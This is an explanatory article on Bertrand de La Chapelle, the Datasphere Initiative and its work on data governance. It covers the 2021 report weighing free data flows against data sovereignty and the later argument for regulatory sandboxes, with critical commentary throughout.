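# Bertrand de La Chapelle and the Datasphere Initiative on data governance and sovereignty

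## Who Bertrand de La Chapelle was and how the Datasphere Initiative began

Bertrand de La Chapelle (1958–2026) was a French engineer, diplomat and organiser of international talks on how to govern the internet. In his last years he turned to the question of who may hold data, use it and move it across borders, and under whose law. He wrote a 2021 report on this with Lorrayne Porciuncula, a former adviser at the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy economies. The report led to the Datasphere Initiative, a Geneva non-profit that works on rules for data crossing borders. Its founders use "datasphere" to mean all the world's data, together with the people who use it and the norms they follow. De La Chapelle died in Paris on 26 August 2026, aged 67, and the initiative continues under Porciuncula.

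### Career

He came to internet policy from engineering and business. He studied at the École Polytechnique, an elite engineering school, then at Sciences Po, and in 1986 graduated from the École Nationale d'Administration, which trained France's senior civil servants. He became a diplomat the same year and soon joined the staff of the minister for European affairs. He co-founded Virtools, which made interactive 3D software, and ran it from 1994 to 1998, according to Domain Brief's *Bertrand de La Chapelle, Gründer des Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, ist gestorben*. Dassault Systèmes later bought the company.

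In 1998 he took charge of a new information-technology unit at the French foreign ministry. Pierre Bonis, who joined the unit in 2001 and now heads the French domain registry, describes it in Afnic's *Bertrand de la Chapelle, une incarnation de la gouvernance de l’internet* (2026) as a "mission" rather than an ordinary bureau. Its staff had to travel, listen and persuade. Much of that work was for the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations conference held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. De La Chapelle had spent 2001 and 2002 studying how governments and others might make global rules together, according to ITU's *Biography of Bertrand de la Chapelle, Editor, OpenWSIS Initiative*. He took part in the summit first as a diplomat and later, Bonis writes, on behalf of civil society.

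He had been studying multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society, technical bodies and academics all take part in making rules. The usual alternative is a treaty, which governments negotiate among themselves. He worked on the multistakeholder approach for the rest of his career. He was France's special envoy for the information society from 2006 to 2010. For two years he was also vice-chair of the committee through which governments advise ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. He sat on ICANN's board from December 2010 to November 2013. The directors were then deciding whether to allow many new domain endings beyond .com and what to do about .xxx, which Murphy (2026), in *Former ICANN director Bertrand de La Chapelle dies*, remembers as controversial at the time.

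### The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network

In 2012 he and Paul Fehlinger started the Internet & Jurisdiction Project, which became the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network. De La Chapelle served as its executive director. The project brought governments, companies and civil society together to develop a common procedure for fairly handling requests from a court or police force in one country to a company in another. He wrote in a form for ICANN that the project dealt with requests to seize domain names, take down content, and identify users in cases about speech.

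He and Fehlinger wrote in 2016 that without such a procedure, states that each apply their own law to the whole internet create "a legal competition that makes the problem harder". They wanted cooperation that crossed borders as the internet does. The network held conferences in Paris in 2016, Ottawa in 2018 and Berlin in 2019. Domain Brief concludes that he did not solve the question but brought together the people who had to answer it.

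This work led easily to data, because a request to identify a user is a request for data, often held on a server abroad. Governments were also legislating separately on data, as they had on content. In *Hello Datasphere*, De La Chapelle and Porciuncula (2022) call this a "legal arms race", applying the 2016 argument to data. The network had set up a data programme by then. Porciuncula directed it in 2020 and 2021, after six years at the OECD, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Lorrayne Porciuncula*.

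### The dispute over data that crosses borders

Suppose a woman in São Paulo books a hotel room in Lisbon through a Dutch company's website. The company keeps its records on servers in Virginia, and when she asks to change the dates, a contractor in Manila opens her booking. Her name, card number and travel plans now involve five countries, several of which could plausibly claim that their law applies. If the Portuguese police want to see the booking, they have to ask a Dutch company for a record stored in the United States.

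Supporters of the free flow of data hold that data should cross borders by default, with restrictions as exceptions. In their view, the data in the booking can cross borders without anyone's permission, and a government that wants to stop any of it has to give a reason.

Data sovereignty is harder to define, because people use the term to mean control over data but disagree about who should have it. States, companies, individuals and communities such as indigenous peoples all claim it. A Brazilian official might mean that Brazilian law should govern the record wherever it is, while the traveller might mean that she should decide who sees it.

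Data localisation is a more definite term for a legal requirement to store or process data, or keep a copy of it, inside a country. A mild version would require the Dutch company to keep a copy of the booking in Brazil but impose no other restrictions. A strict one would stop the contractor in Manila from opening the file. Governments often defend such rules in the name of sovereignty, but a state can also assert sovereignty by extending its law to companies abroad, wherever their servers are. De La Chapelle and Porciuncula treat these as separate ways of reasserting control.

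Localisation has spread quickly, from 67 barriers in 35 countries in 2017 to 144 in 62 countries in 2021, according to a count that De La Chapelle and Porciuncula cite. The count comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that argues against these barriers, so a party to the dispute decided what counts as one. Arner, Castellano and Selga (2023) describe the same trend without relying on that count. In *The Transnational Data Governance Problem*, they argue that the United States, the European Union and China hold irreconcilable positions on controlling the digital world, and that the split threatens both the infrastructure and the rules of the global data economy.

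The debate has more than two camps. Digital Watch's *Launch of the Datasphere Initiative* (2022) reports that Shamika Sirimanne, of the UN's trade and development body, asked for data to move as freely as possible and for everyone to share fairly in the gains. Alison Gillwald, of the think tank Research ICT Africa, told the same audience that business practice around data in Africa was mostly extractive. Someone with that worry may accept data crossing borders but object strongly to the terms on which it leaves. Multistakeholder governance is a separate question, since it concerns who writes the rules. A government could favour free flow and still want to set the rules by treaty.

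### How the initiative began

The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *We Need to Talk About Data* appeared in April 2021, at an online conference that the network ran with Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The report discussed "the governance of the Datasphere" before any organisation of that name existed. In June the network began to incubate one, setting priorities, approaching partners and looking for money. These dates come from the Datasphere Initiative's *About us*, which also puts the first meeting of the initiative's own network of supporters in December 2021.

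The public launch took place online on 5 April 2022, alongside a G7 meeting hosted by the German government. According to the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Datasphere Initiative* (2021), 490 people from 72 countries registered. At the launch, the organisers released an atlas of more than 260 organisations that work on data governance. De La Chapelle closed the event by setting out three lines of work: a platform for dialogue, a hub for research, and a lab for testing new tools and rules.

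The initiative became a legal entity on 22 September 2022, as a not-for-profit foundation under Swiss law. Its first trustees were Michael Kende, a digital development specialist at the World Bank, as chair; Anne Carblanc, a former head of digital economy policy at the OECD; and Stéphane Duguin, chief executive of the CyberPeace Institute. The foundation gives its mission as "Build agile frameworks to responsibly unlock the value of data for all". It publishes research, trains officials and brings regulators and companies together.

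Porciuncula ran the initiative from the start as Executive Director. De La Chapelle was Chief Vision Officer by October 2021, when he gave a talk at the Aspen Institute France that appears in the Datasphere Initiative's *Governing the Datasphere* (2021). The Datasphere Initiative's (2022) announcement of the foundation places him among the colleagues who would support her, and quotes him as executive director of the older network, a post he kept. He therefore headed the organisation that created the initiative, and was a senior officer of the initiative itself but never its head. This is a reason to read the initiative's publications with care, since only some of them carry his name.

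*Our team*, the Datasphere Initiative's staff page, lists Porciuncula, de La Chapelle and Carolina Rossini, who was director of research and partnerships in 2022, as co-founders. But the organisation's *Martin Hullin* page also describes Hullin, the first deputy executive director and now a trustee, as "a founder". All four were on the staff when the foundation was created. The safest description is that the network launched the initiative, these four people built it, and Porciuncula led them.

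The money came from a wide range of places. Past and present donors in the Datasphere Initiative's *How we are funded* include:

- the governments of Germany and Switzerland, and ministries in Britain and Japan
- Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Brazilian delivery company iFood
- the Hewlett Foundation, the Omidyar Network, Schmidt Futures and the Bertelsmann Stiftung
- UNICEF, the UN Development Programme and CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee

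The initiative states that no funder directs or controls it. The breadth of its donor list gives this claim some support, since no obvious single interest unites UNICEF and Meta. But the list gives neither amounts nor dates, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the budget came from companies whose business depends on moving data across borders. The donors are also close to the initiative's work. Speakers from six of them (Google, Microsoft, the Hewlett Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the Japanese ministry and the Swiss government) took part in the 2022 launch, and Hullin has directed a programme at the Bertelsmann Stiftung since October 2023. These facts make outside evidence more valuable when the initiative's proposals favour its donors, though they do not show that money shaped its conclusions.

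De La Chapelle's death did not interrupt the foundation's leadership. Six weeks before he died, Porciuncula and her deputy, Sophie Tomlinson, presented a report in Lisbon on companies and AI sandboxes, which are supervised settings for testing AI systems or the rules that apply to them (Datasphere Initiative, *Bridging governance and growth*, 2026). The foundation now lists him as co-founder "in memoriam". A separate non-profit in his name will pay for fellowships in internet and global governance (Datasphere Initiative, *Bertrand de La Chapelle*).

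### The word "datasphere"

The founders did not coin the word "datasphere", and they misdate one of its early uses. *Hello Datasphere* traces the word to the 1980s and gives as its example Douglas Rushkoff, an American media theorist who called the datasphere "our new natural environment". But the book it cites for the phrase, *Media Virus!*, came out in 1994. The earliest citations in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction are both from 1989: Dan Simmons's novel *Hyperion*, whose narrator calls up information from the datasphere, and a message on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. Rushkoff's *Cyberia*, also from 1994, uses the word for a web of telecommunications and computer networks, which is close to what most people then called cyberspace.

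The modern policy sense of "datasphere" starts with Bergé, Grumbach and Zeno-Zencovich (2018), in *The ‘Datasphere’, Data Flows Beyond Control, and the Challenges for Law*. They shifted the word's meaning from the cables to the data that passes through them. Their datasphere is all the information on earth, of natural or social origin, that people can capture in digital form and that machines store, transmit and transform. They use "cyberspace" mostly for the networks and technical equipment, along with the social activity these allow. They compared the datasphere with the atmosphere, the hydrosphere and the lithosphere, the planet's layers of air, water and rock. The comparison suggests something that surrounds everyone and is little constrained by borders.

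They then split the legal problem into three parts. For data at rest, the question is where it is physically stored, which for the hotel booking is Virginia. For data in motion, it is what happens when someone combines it with other data, such as the traveller's card history. Data in action directs what people do in a territory. Uber's software, for example, sends drivers around a city, but The Conversation's *We need new laws to regulate the world’s newest frontier* points out that national labour law in many places does not cover them.

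De La Chapelle and Porciuncula kept the holistic ambition and added people and rules. They define the datasphere as a complex system of "all types of data and their dynamic interactions with human groups and norms". Human groups are everyone who produces, holds or uses data, often with very unequal power. Norms include treaties, statutes, contracts, terms of service, customs, technical standards and software code. Bergé and colleagues treat law as an attempt to bring order to the flow of data, whereas the newer definition makes law part of the datasphere. A Brazilian privacy statute and the Dutch company's terms of service therefore belong to it as much as the booking does. A government that passes a data law thus changes the system it is trying to govern. The founders later developed this idea into the claim that the datasphere is a complex adaptive system.

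The addition makes the concept so broad that it is hard to say what would fall outside it, since almost any human activity now touches data or a rule about data. In *Data Governance and the Datasphere Literature Review*, Davies (2022) finds the three-part scheme useful for comparing health data with other kinds, but observes that its authors notice unequal power without specifying how anyone should govern it. Davies was a fellow of the initiative, and de La Chapelle reviewed his paper.

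Davies also tests the comparison with the atmosphere. Air existed before people did, but a public sphere exists only because people come together, and one person can belong to several. On that model there might be many dataspheres. In 2004 a writer named Updegrove proposed one for each of the world's six billion people, ideally under that person's control. The initiative chose to speak of a single datasphere, which suits an argument for global cooperation but is less accurate for places where little of life is online. Davies points out that nearly three billion people still had no internet connection when he wrote.

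## The 2021 report on free data flows and data sovereignty

De La Chapelle and Porciuncula wrote the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *We Need to Talk About Data* because they thought the phrases "free flow of data" and "data sovereignty" were obscuring the underlying problems. The Network called the phrases "dueling slogans" when it announced the report on 6 April 2021. De La Chapelle and Porciuncula set out to learn what worried people on each side, and then to suggest ways to address those worries without requiring anyone to pick a slogan.

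### How the authors made it

The network's staff held interviews and online roundtables with officials, companies, academics and campaigners. They also surveyed the network's community, which sent over a hundred contributions. Germany's economics ministry supported the work, and the secretariat took sole responsibility for the text.

The acknowledgements name about 60 of the people consulted. They include Vint Cerf of Google; staff of Facebook, Microsoft and Intel; a director of Brazil's data protection authority; and a lawyer from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Only one comes from an African institution, the African Union Commission, and none comes from a Chinese, Russian or Indian institution or an indigenous organisation. The list is partial, so others may have taken part, but it names few people from the places where governments and communities press hardest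 for data sovereignty.

Each part of the report ends with anonymous quotations from these conversations. Anonymity probably made officials more candid, but it also prevents readers from knowing whether a regulator or a company that sells cloud storage called data sovereignty "really detrimental to the future of the internet".

### Why data is not like oil

The report credits the line "data is the new oil" to Clive Humby, the mathematician behind Tesco's loyalty card, who coined it in 2006. It argues that the comparison is misleading because people and machines produce data, the supply is not finite, and no region has natural deposits of it. A government that takes the comparison literally may hoard data at home, tax its use, or break up large technology companies as the United States broke up Standard Oil. The link to breakups is somewhat doubtful, since the case for breaking up a company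 with too much market power does not depend on whether its product resembles oil.

More importantly, data is both non-rivalrous and excludable. One person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, but whoever holds the data can keep others out with a password, a licence or a price. Oil is excludable too, but nobody else can use a litre that one driver has burned. Data sometimes becomes more valuable as more people use it, as when drivers share their locations and improve the traffic map for all of them. After a leak, the holder can no longer exclude others, because nobody can recall every copy.

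To show how sharing creates value, the report gives the example of two people with one picture each. If each gives the other a copy, both have two pictures, for a total of four. The report writes this as "1 + 1 = 4".

The sum counts copies. If *n* people each start with a different picture and share it with everyone else, each person ends up with *n* pictures, which makes *n*² copies of only *n* different pictures. A hundred people would have 10,000 files but only 100 different pictures, and most people might never open the 99 they received.

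The value depends on what each picture is worth to the people who did not take it. Suppose a picture is worth 1 to its owner and *a* to anyone else. After sharing, the total value is *n* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1), because each of the *n* people receives *n* − 1 pictures from others. For two people this is 2 + 2*a*, which equals 4 only if *a* is 1, meaning each person values the other's picture as much as their own. If *a* is 0, sharing produces four files but no new value. Something like a customer list is useful partly because rivals lack it, so sharing it would also reduce its value to its owner.

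De La Chapelle and Porciuncula say that the result can be much more than 4, or much less. Joining an accurate database to a corrupt one can ruin both. Their example of a large gain is combining a list of people with a list of shopping habits that uses matching codes. This is an odd choice for a report concerned with privacy, because joining two such lists identifies anonymous shoppers.

### Why use matters more than storage

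Cloud companies copy data to several places for safety and split it into pieces to process it faster. The 2021 report argues that politicians still tend to picture data in a vault, and so they legislate about where it should be stored. Even when the location is clear, it is only one of many links between the data and a country.

Suppose a Canadian company sells inhalers that record when and where people with asthma use them. It has users in Germany and Brazil, and it keeps all their records in one dataset, at a data centre in Ireland that belongs to an American cloud company. EU privacy law protects the users in Germany, and Brazilian law protects those in Brazil. Canada can regulate the manufacturer. American authorities can use the CLOUD Act to demand records from the cloud company, even though the servers are in Ireland. The manufacturer cannot follow just one of these laws, and the cloud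 company might have to break European law to obey an American order.

If the dataset were moved to Brazil, Brazilian police could seize the servers more easily, but the other claims would hardly change. The patients have more reason to care who uses the records than where they are stored. City planners could use them to find the streets with the worst air, and an insurer could use them to raise the patients' premiums. Both could use the same server, so a rule about storage would not separate one use from the other.

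An unnamed interviewee pointed out that location still matters in one way, because police can arrest the staff of a data centre in their own country. This may be much of the attraction of a local data centre for a government that foreign companies otherwise ignore.

### The case for free flow, and the worries about it

Data on the internet crosses borders unless someone stops it, because its route depends on how networks connect rather than on national borders. De La Chapelle and Porciuncula therefore treat free flow as the technical default and warn that forcing borders onto the network would make it less resilient. This is sound as engineering but does not settle what the law should be, because a default is only what happens when nobody intervenes. They also list several tools, such as filtering and blocking by location, that have made intervention easier.

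They sort the worries about free flow into three overlapping groups:

- Security: states want to protect military and government data from foreign spies, obtain evidence held abroad without slow treaty requests, and avoid suppliers that answer to another government.
- Economics: countries fear that the wealth, jobs and tax revenue from their citizens' data will end up elsewhere.
- Human rights: people worry about surveillance by states and companies, and about harassment and disinformation from abroad.

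The report also attributes the bitterness of the argument partly to earlier disputes over free trade. Someone who watched a local factory close after a trade deal has reason to be wary when officials promise that free data flows will benefit everyone.

### Sovereignty and its side effects

*We Need to Talk About Data* compares "data sovereignty" to a Rorschach test, the inkblots in which people see whatever is on their minds. Some cloud providers use the term for a service in which customers hold their own encryption keys, which has nothing to do with territory. One interviewee distinguished "hard" sovereignty, under which citizens' data stays in the country, from "soft" sovereignty, under which it can go anywhere as long as the government can get a copy.

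Most of their criticism concerns data localisation. They predict that:

- small local clouds will often be less secure than large foreign ones, and banks will find fraud harder to detect
- some foreign services will avoid the country, while local firms pay more and struggle to expand abroad
- other states will retaliate or copy the measure, and repressive governments will use "data protection" as cover for surveillance
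- large global companies will gain, because only they can afford separate infrastructure in every market

To illustrate the last prediction, suppose compliance costs $200,000 a year in each of ten countries. A firm with revenue of $5 million would spend 40% of it on compliance, while a firm with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.04%. The report's own evidence is thin, however. Its source on fraud and security is the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, and it cites no studies for its statement that "research shows" a loss of productivity.

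"We Need to Talk About Data" calls for "more nuance", but one of its headings declares that data sovereignty is "peddled as a panacea", and a separate section covers the pitfalls of sovereignty. The report also has a section on concerns about free flow, but it words them more cautiously. The dominance of a few companies "raises fears", and those companies' anticompetitive practices are "perceived", whereas the bad effects of sovereignty measures are "to be anticipated". The report plainly favours free data flows. That is a respectable position, but it makes the report less neutral than its promise to unpack both phrases suggests.

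Early reactions did little to test the report. *Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network report frames debate around data*, a notice from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quoted Anne Josephine Flanagan of the World Economic Forum, who called data "foundational and complex". In *Talking about data with Jeni Tennison* (2021), the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network interviewed Tennison, a data specialist at the Open Data Institute, who saw much confusion about what people mean by data sovereignty. Both women had been consulted for the report. A columnist for APC, an association of civil-society groups, has made a similar complaint about "binaries" in writing on data, and blames vested interests for some of the shallowest work.

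### What they proposed instead

De La Chapelle and Porciuncula would let data move freely and regulate what people do with it. In the inhaler case, a law could forbid the insurer from using the records, wherever the servers are. They admit that enforcement across borders would be difficult. For example, a Brazilian regulator that caught an insurer in Singapore breaking the law would still have to enforce the penalty there.

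Countries with similar protections could also form zones of trust, within which data moves freely. The European Union works this way, and it admits outsiders whose protections it judges adequate. But members have to agree on a lot first. The EU and the United States tried with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, and the EU's top court struck down Privacy Shield in 2020. The authors expect that smaller countries might be left out. In another version, data would move freely inside a cloud company's own network, and jurisdiction would depend on where the company is incorporated and where people use the data. This would suit the United States, where several of the largest cloud companies are based, better than it would suit Brazil.

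The report suggests that rules for the datasphere could borrow from the law of the sea, air and outer space. A coastal state has sovereignty over waters up to 12 nautical miles from its shore and narrower rights, mainly over resources, up to 200. No state owns the high seas beyond that, and none may claim outer space. States might likewise have exclusive authority over some parts of the datasphere, partial authority over others, and shared authority over the rest. Brazil might then have exclusive authority over a hospital file that nobody abroad uses, and partial authority over its own patients' half of the inhaler records. All the countries involved might share authority over statistics drawn from the whole dataset.

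It is hard to see how anyone would draw these lines. A surveyor can measure the distance from a coast, but the report offers no equivalent for data. The comparison with air supports the opposite conclusion, since international law gives each state complete sovereignty over the airspace above it. The report begins with "Beware of analogies", and that warning applies to this analogy too, though the report offers it only as something lawyers might explore.

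Finally, they ask states to take responsibility for the effects of their laws abroad. They rely on the Tunis Agenda, a text from the UN summit that de La Chapelle had taken part in. One of its sentences gives states authority over internet policy, and the next adds "rights and responsibilities" on international questions. The authors read this as full authority at home and a duty of restraint elsewhere. Democracies would have to show restraint too, since their laws also have effects abroad. For example, some American news sites blocked European readers after the EU's privacy law took effect. However, nothing compels a state to hold back, and two sentences of a non-binding text are a weak basis for the duty. The authors also want room for experiments, including regulatory sandboxes, and think new institutions might be necessary.

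### Who gets the value

The unequal distribution of profits from data gives developing countries a better argument for sovereignty than a wish to own data centres does. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, cites estimates in its *Input to CSTD Inter-Sessional Panel Meeting on Data Governance for Development* (2026) that one country has 45% of the world's data centres and that two have 90% of the computing capacity built for AI. Large technology companies collect data across the Global South, process it elsewhere and keep most of the gain. The South Centre concludes that governments need the freedom to restrict data flows, including by localisation. IT for Change (2026), an Indian non-profit, likewise links the dispute between free flows and sovereignty to countries' unequal ability to generate value from data. In eTrade for all's *Governing Global Data Flows and Exchanges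 for Digital Trade*, a speaker describes one remedy, an Indian government committee's proposal that communities should own "community data" collectively and claim it from platforms.

The example with the pictures helps their case, because it works only if both people share. If she gives him a copy and he gives none back, she still has one picture and he has two. The total value is 2 + *a*, and he gets all of the gain. Data is non-rivalrous, so she has lost nothing, but it is also excludable, so he can keep whatever he makes from the pair to himself. A country whose farmers use a foreign app may be worse off than she is, because the app collects the data directly and may leave nobody in the country with a copy.

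De La Chapelle and Porciuncula accept that countries expect a fair share, and they list fair distribution among their common objectives. But they argue that local storage will not bring it about, because data is worth little without the skills and machines to analyse it. One interviewee also told them that cloud companies do not build data centres when a country demands localisation. This is a good argument against localisation, but it does not resolve the larger complaint about who should get the value, a question they raise but do not answer.

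The South Centre's own success stories suggest that the two sides could agree on more than they do. It praises DHIS2, open-source health data software used in more than 75 developing countries, because governments can run it without depending on a vendor. It also praises India's AgriStack, a set of national farming registries that relies on farmers' consent. As the South Centre describes them, neither needs a ban on sending data abroad. According to APC, UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, also argues that rights to access, control and use data matter more than ownership. In Global Issues' *New approach needed to make digital data flow beneficial for all* (2021), UNCTAD's Shamika Sirimanne says that the lack of a global framework makes it harder for countries to benefit from the digital economy and protect privacy.

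Indigenous data sovereignty is a different claim, and the report handles it less well. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance promotes indigenous peoples' authority over how others collect, own and use data about them, based on a UN declaration of their rights. Individual consent is not enough to protect them, because a study of disease in a small community can harm everyone in it, even if every participant consented. The report calls the claim an "extensive interpretation" of data sovereignty and discusses it under a heading about other actors' "appropriation" of the concept. Yet one of its interviewees said that people discuss data sovereignty most often in relation to indigenous populations.

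The pitfalls of localisation have little bearing on this claim, since a people may want control over records wherever they are stored. The report responds more usefully when it suggests data trusts and cooperatives, and a "responsible self-determination" that starts from individuals and the groups they belong to. It does not explain who would prevail if a people and its government disagreed.

### What has happened to localisation

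The most recent broad count comes from the OECD's *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, which found 100 measures in 40 countries by early 2023. More than two-thirds both required local storage and prohibited the data from leaving. The Digital Cooperation Organization still relied on that count in March 2026 and added that more than half of the measures dated from after 2015 (DCO, 2026). The OECD's total is lower than the 144 barriers the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) counted for 2021, but the two organisations count different things.

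The OECD paper supports several of the report's predictions. Businesses in electronic payments, cloud computing and air travel reported higher operating costs, more exposure to fraud and cyberattacks, and less resilience to shocks. These firms have to comply, so they have reason to stress the costs, but they also know where their systems fail. Retaliation is harder to establish. The spread of localisation fits the report's idea of a legal arms race, but it would look much the same if governments were reacting separately to the same few companies.

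More countries now let companies store data anywhere as long as the authorities can reach it, according to the guide to the OECD paper by the Hinrich Foundation, which works on trade. This newer kind of rule fits the report's argument that access matters more than location. Most of these countries are OECD members. One plausible reason is that rich countries can make foreign companies comply without having the servers at home, while poorer ones feel they need something they can seize.

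The OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) used a business questionnaire and a model of world trade to estimate the effects on trade and output. ITIF titled its summary *Data Flow, Data Storage Prohibitions Could Have Sizeable Impact on Global GDP* (2025). Even a large effect on world output would not resolve the South Centre's objection, since world output can grow while a poor country's share of it shrinks.

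Restrictions also apply to non-personal data. López González, Del Giovane and Ferencz (2025), in *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Flow of Non-Personal Data*, identified 124 measures and judged that over half were likely to hinder trade. López González was among those consulted for the 2021 report, which called for one global debate across all sectors, but his team wants to "make the problem smaller" by debating specific issues one at a time.

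### Where the talks stand in 2026

In 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed Data Free Flow with Trust, a Japanese formula that de La Chapelle and Porciuncula welcomed as an attempt at reconciliation. The formula is easy to endorse because it does not specify who decides which countries deserve trust. At a UN forum in 2023, the operator of a Japanese internet exchange asked why anyone needed a new authority to verify data flows, according to the automated summary in Digital Watch's *Operationalizing data free flow with trust*. UN members used similar wording in the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, in which they promised to consult on easing data flows "with trust".

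Trade agreements have gone further, but among smaller groups of countries. The trans-Pacific trade pact CPTPP and the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada were the first to include binding clauses on data flows, with exceptions for aims such as privacy and national security. The South Centre reports that governments in Southeast Asia expected to sign a regional digital economy agreement in November 2026. These pacts resemble the zones of trust in the 2021 report and have the same drawback for countries outside them. The World Trade Organization has a far wider membership but is moving slowly. Its head told a meeting on 30 November that no negotiating area had returned to substantive negotiations (*Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026). The three chairs who reported to that meeting dealt with development, agriculture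 and fisheries, not data.

China has meanwhile set up its own institution, the World Data Organization, which opened in Beijing in March 2026. It reportedly has more than 200 members from over 40 countries, including companies, universities and think tanks. It aims to reduce the cost of complying with different national data rules.

The UN has come closest to holding the debate that de La Chapelle and Porciuncula asked for. Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance* describes a UN working group of 27 states and 27 members from business, civil society, universities and technical bodies. One of its four tracks deals with data flows and another with sharing the benefits. At the first meeting, in May 2025, the United States argued that state sovereignty means data governance belongs at the national level, and that the group should not write universal principles. American negotiators had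 promoted free flow for decades, so the slogans of free data flows and data sovereignty no longer belong to two clearly separate camps.

The group works by consensus, and its chair records disagreements in a separate note. It planned its sixth meeting for April 2026 but held it in June, with a first draft of its report on the agenda, according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*. The report is due at the General Assembly session that began in September. UNCTAD's notice for the *8th meeting*, set for 4 and 5 November, still listed preparing the report as the meeting's purpose.

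## From the datasphere as a complex system to sandboxes for data

In *Hello Datasphere*, de La Chapelle and Porciuncula give a theoretical reason for the experiments they had called for the year before. They describe the datasphere as a complex adaptive system, in which a very large number of connected agents each change their behaviour in response to their surroundings and one another. A flock of birds is the usual example. Each bird keeps close to its neighbours without hitting them, and the flock takes shape without a leader or a plan.

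### The argument

Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Billions of people and organisations produce and use data, and each adapts to what the others do.
2. Some of them, mainly governments and large companies, also write rules for the rest.
3. Their reactions feed back on one another, so a small change can have large effects that nobody intended or could have predicted.
4. Fixed commands from outside work badly on systems like this.
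5. Whoever governs data should therefore make repeated small adjustments, and will need new institutions to do it.

The second step distinguishes the datasphere from a flock of birds, which cannot choose to change the rules it follows. In the datasphere, a parliament can pass a privacy law, and a platform can rewrite its terms of service overnight. Such changes can have unintended effects. After the EU's privacy law took effect, for example, domain registration companies hid much of the public record of domain owners, which security researchers had used to trace attackers.

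De La Chapelle and Porciuncula again called for a global debate, followed by experiments such as "transnational regulatory sandboxes". States and companies might later agree on broad commitments that would help them coordinate while still acting independently.

### Where it is weak

De La Chapelle and Porciuncula "postulate" that the datasphere is a complex adaptive system, and they offer examples but no model or measurement. The description is hard to dispute, since people do react to one another. But it fits road traffic and the stock market equally well, so readers learn little from it about how data in particular behaves.

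Suppose each new national restriction on data leads other governments to adopt *r* more, on average, and each of those leads to *r* more again. If *r* is below 1, the total number of restrictions, including the original, eventually reaches 1/(1 − *r*). That is 2 if *r* is 0.5, but 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the process never stops. Under the theory, the outcome therefore depends heavily on *r*, but the essay doesn't estimate it. A government would need an estimate to decide whether to worry about retaliation.

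The fourth step is more doubtful. It rests on a general reference to a textbook on complex systems, and fixed rules often work well in such systems. Drivers can constantly adapt to each other safely because everyone keeps to the same side of the road. Governments banned leaded petrol without predicting how every refinery and motorist would respond. De La Chapelle and Porciuncula themselves admired the fixed technical protocols that let the internet's networks connect, and thought data might need something similar.

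Unpredictability can also be a reason for caution. Repeated adjustment suits mistakes that people can undo, such as a bad consent pop-up, which regulators can have redesigned. But nobody can recall or replace a patient's leaked genome. When a mistake is irreversible, a firm limit set in advance may be the better response to uncertainty.

Porciuncula's best reply came in *The Datasphere* (2026), a podcast from the law firm Holland & Knight. She said that legislators often define things that do not exist yet, and that laws should have versions, as software does, so that officials can correct them as they learn. She would keep safeguards in place meanwhile. This position is sensible and withstands the objections above, but it is also milder, since a regulator could easily agree with it without knowing about complex systems.

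She also said that sandboxes let people see how the parts of a system interact and find out which small rules lead to the best overall results. But if effects in a complex system really are out of proportion to their causes, a small test may reveal little about a large rollout. Fifty drivers could try a navigation app for six months without any problem, and the app could still jam a quiet street once half the city used it. A sandbox is better suited to narrower questions, such as whether the app's use of location data is legal.

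### Where sandboxes came from

In programming, a sandbox is a closed environment for running new code without endangering the rest of a system. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) borrowed the idea. It announced the first regulatory sandbox in 2015 and admitted the first firms in November 2016. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited, supervised process in which regulators and organisations test a technology or practice against the rules.

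A firm applies to the FCA's sandbox with a new product and a plan for testing it. If the FCA accepts, it assigns a case officer, who helps with the paperwork and explains the law. The firm then sells the product to a limited number of customers for about six months, hands in a report, and leaves the sandbox, often applying for a full licence. The FCA wanted to see new products early and to help start-ups attract investors who were nervous about how regulators would treat these companies. Other governments quickly copied the sandbox, and by 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

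### What the British sandbox did for its firms

In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied whether entering the FCA's sandbox helped firms raise money. The FCA had admitted 118 firms in five batches, so the researchers could compare firms already inside with firms that would enter later. If an early entrant's funding rose by 30% while a later entrant's rose by 15%, they would attribute the 15-point difference to the sandbox.

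They found that entering the sandbox increased the capital a firm raised by about 15%, or $700,000, over the next two years. The chance of raising any capital rose by 50%. A comparison with similar firms that never entered gave almost the same result. Small and young firms gained most, while firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed a case officer less. The journal version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reported that entrants were more likely to survive and took out more patents.

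Hellmann and his co-authors were less impressed. They separated two effects by estimating, in simplified form:

outcome = *β* × (the firm ever entered) + *γ* × (the firm has already entered) + other factors

Here *β* measures whether the sandbox attracts or selects better firms, and *γ* measures whether firms do better after entering than before. They found some evidence for the first and none for the second. However, their fundraising sample had only 38 sandbox firms and 38 matched firms, so a real gain of 15% could easily go unnoticed.

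The two studies' findings are more similar than they first appear. Cornelli and colleagues found that the extra money came mostly in the first six months, and concluded that investors treat admission as a stamp of approval. If so, much of the benefit comes from being chosen, and a regulator that admitted everyone would have less to offer.

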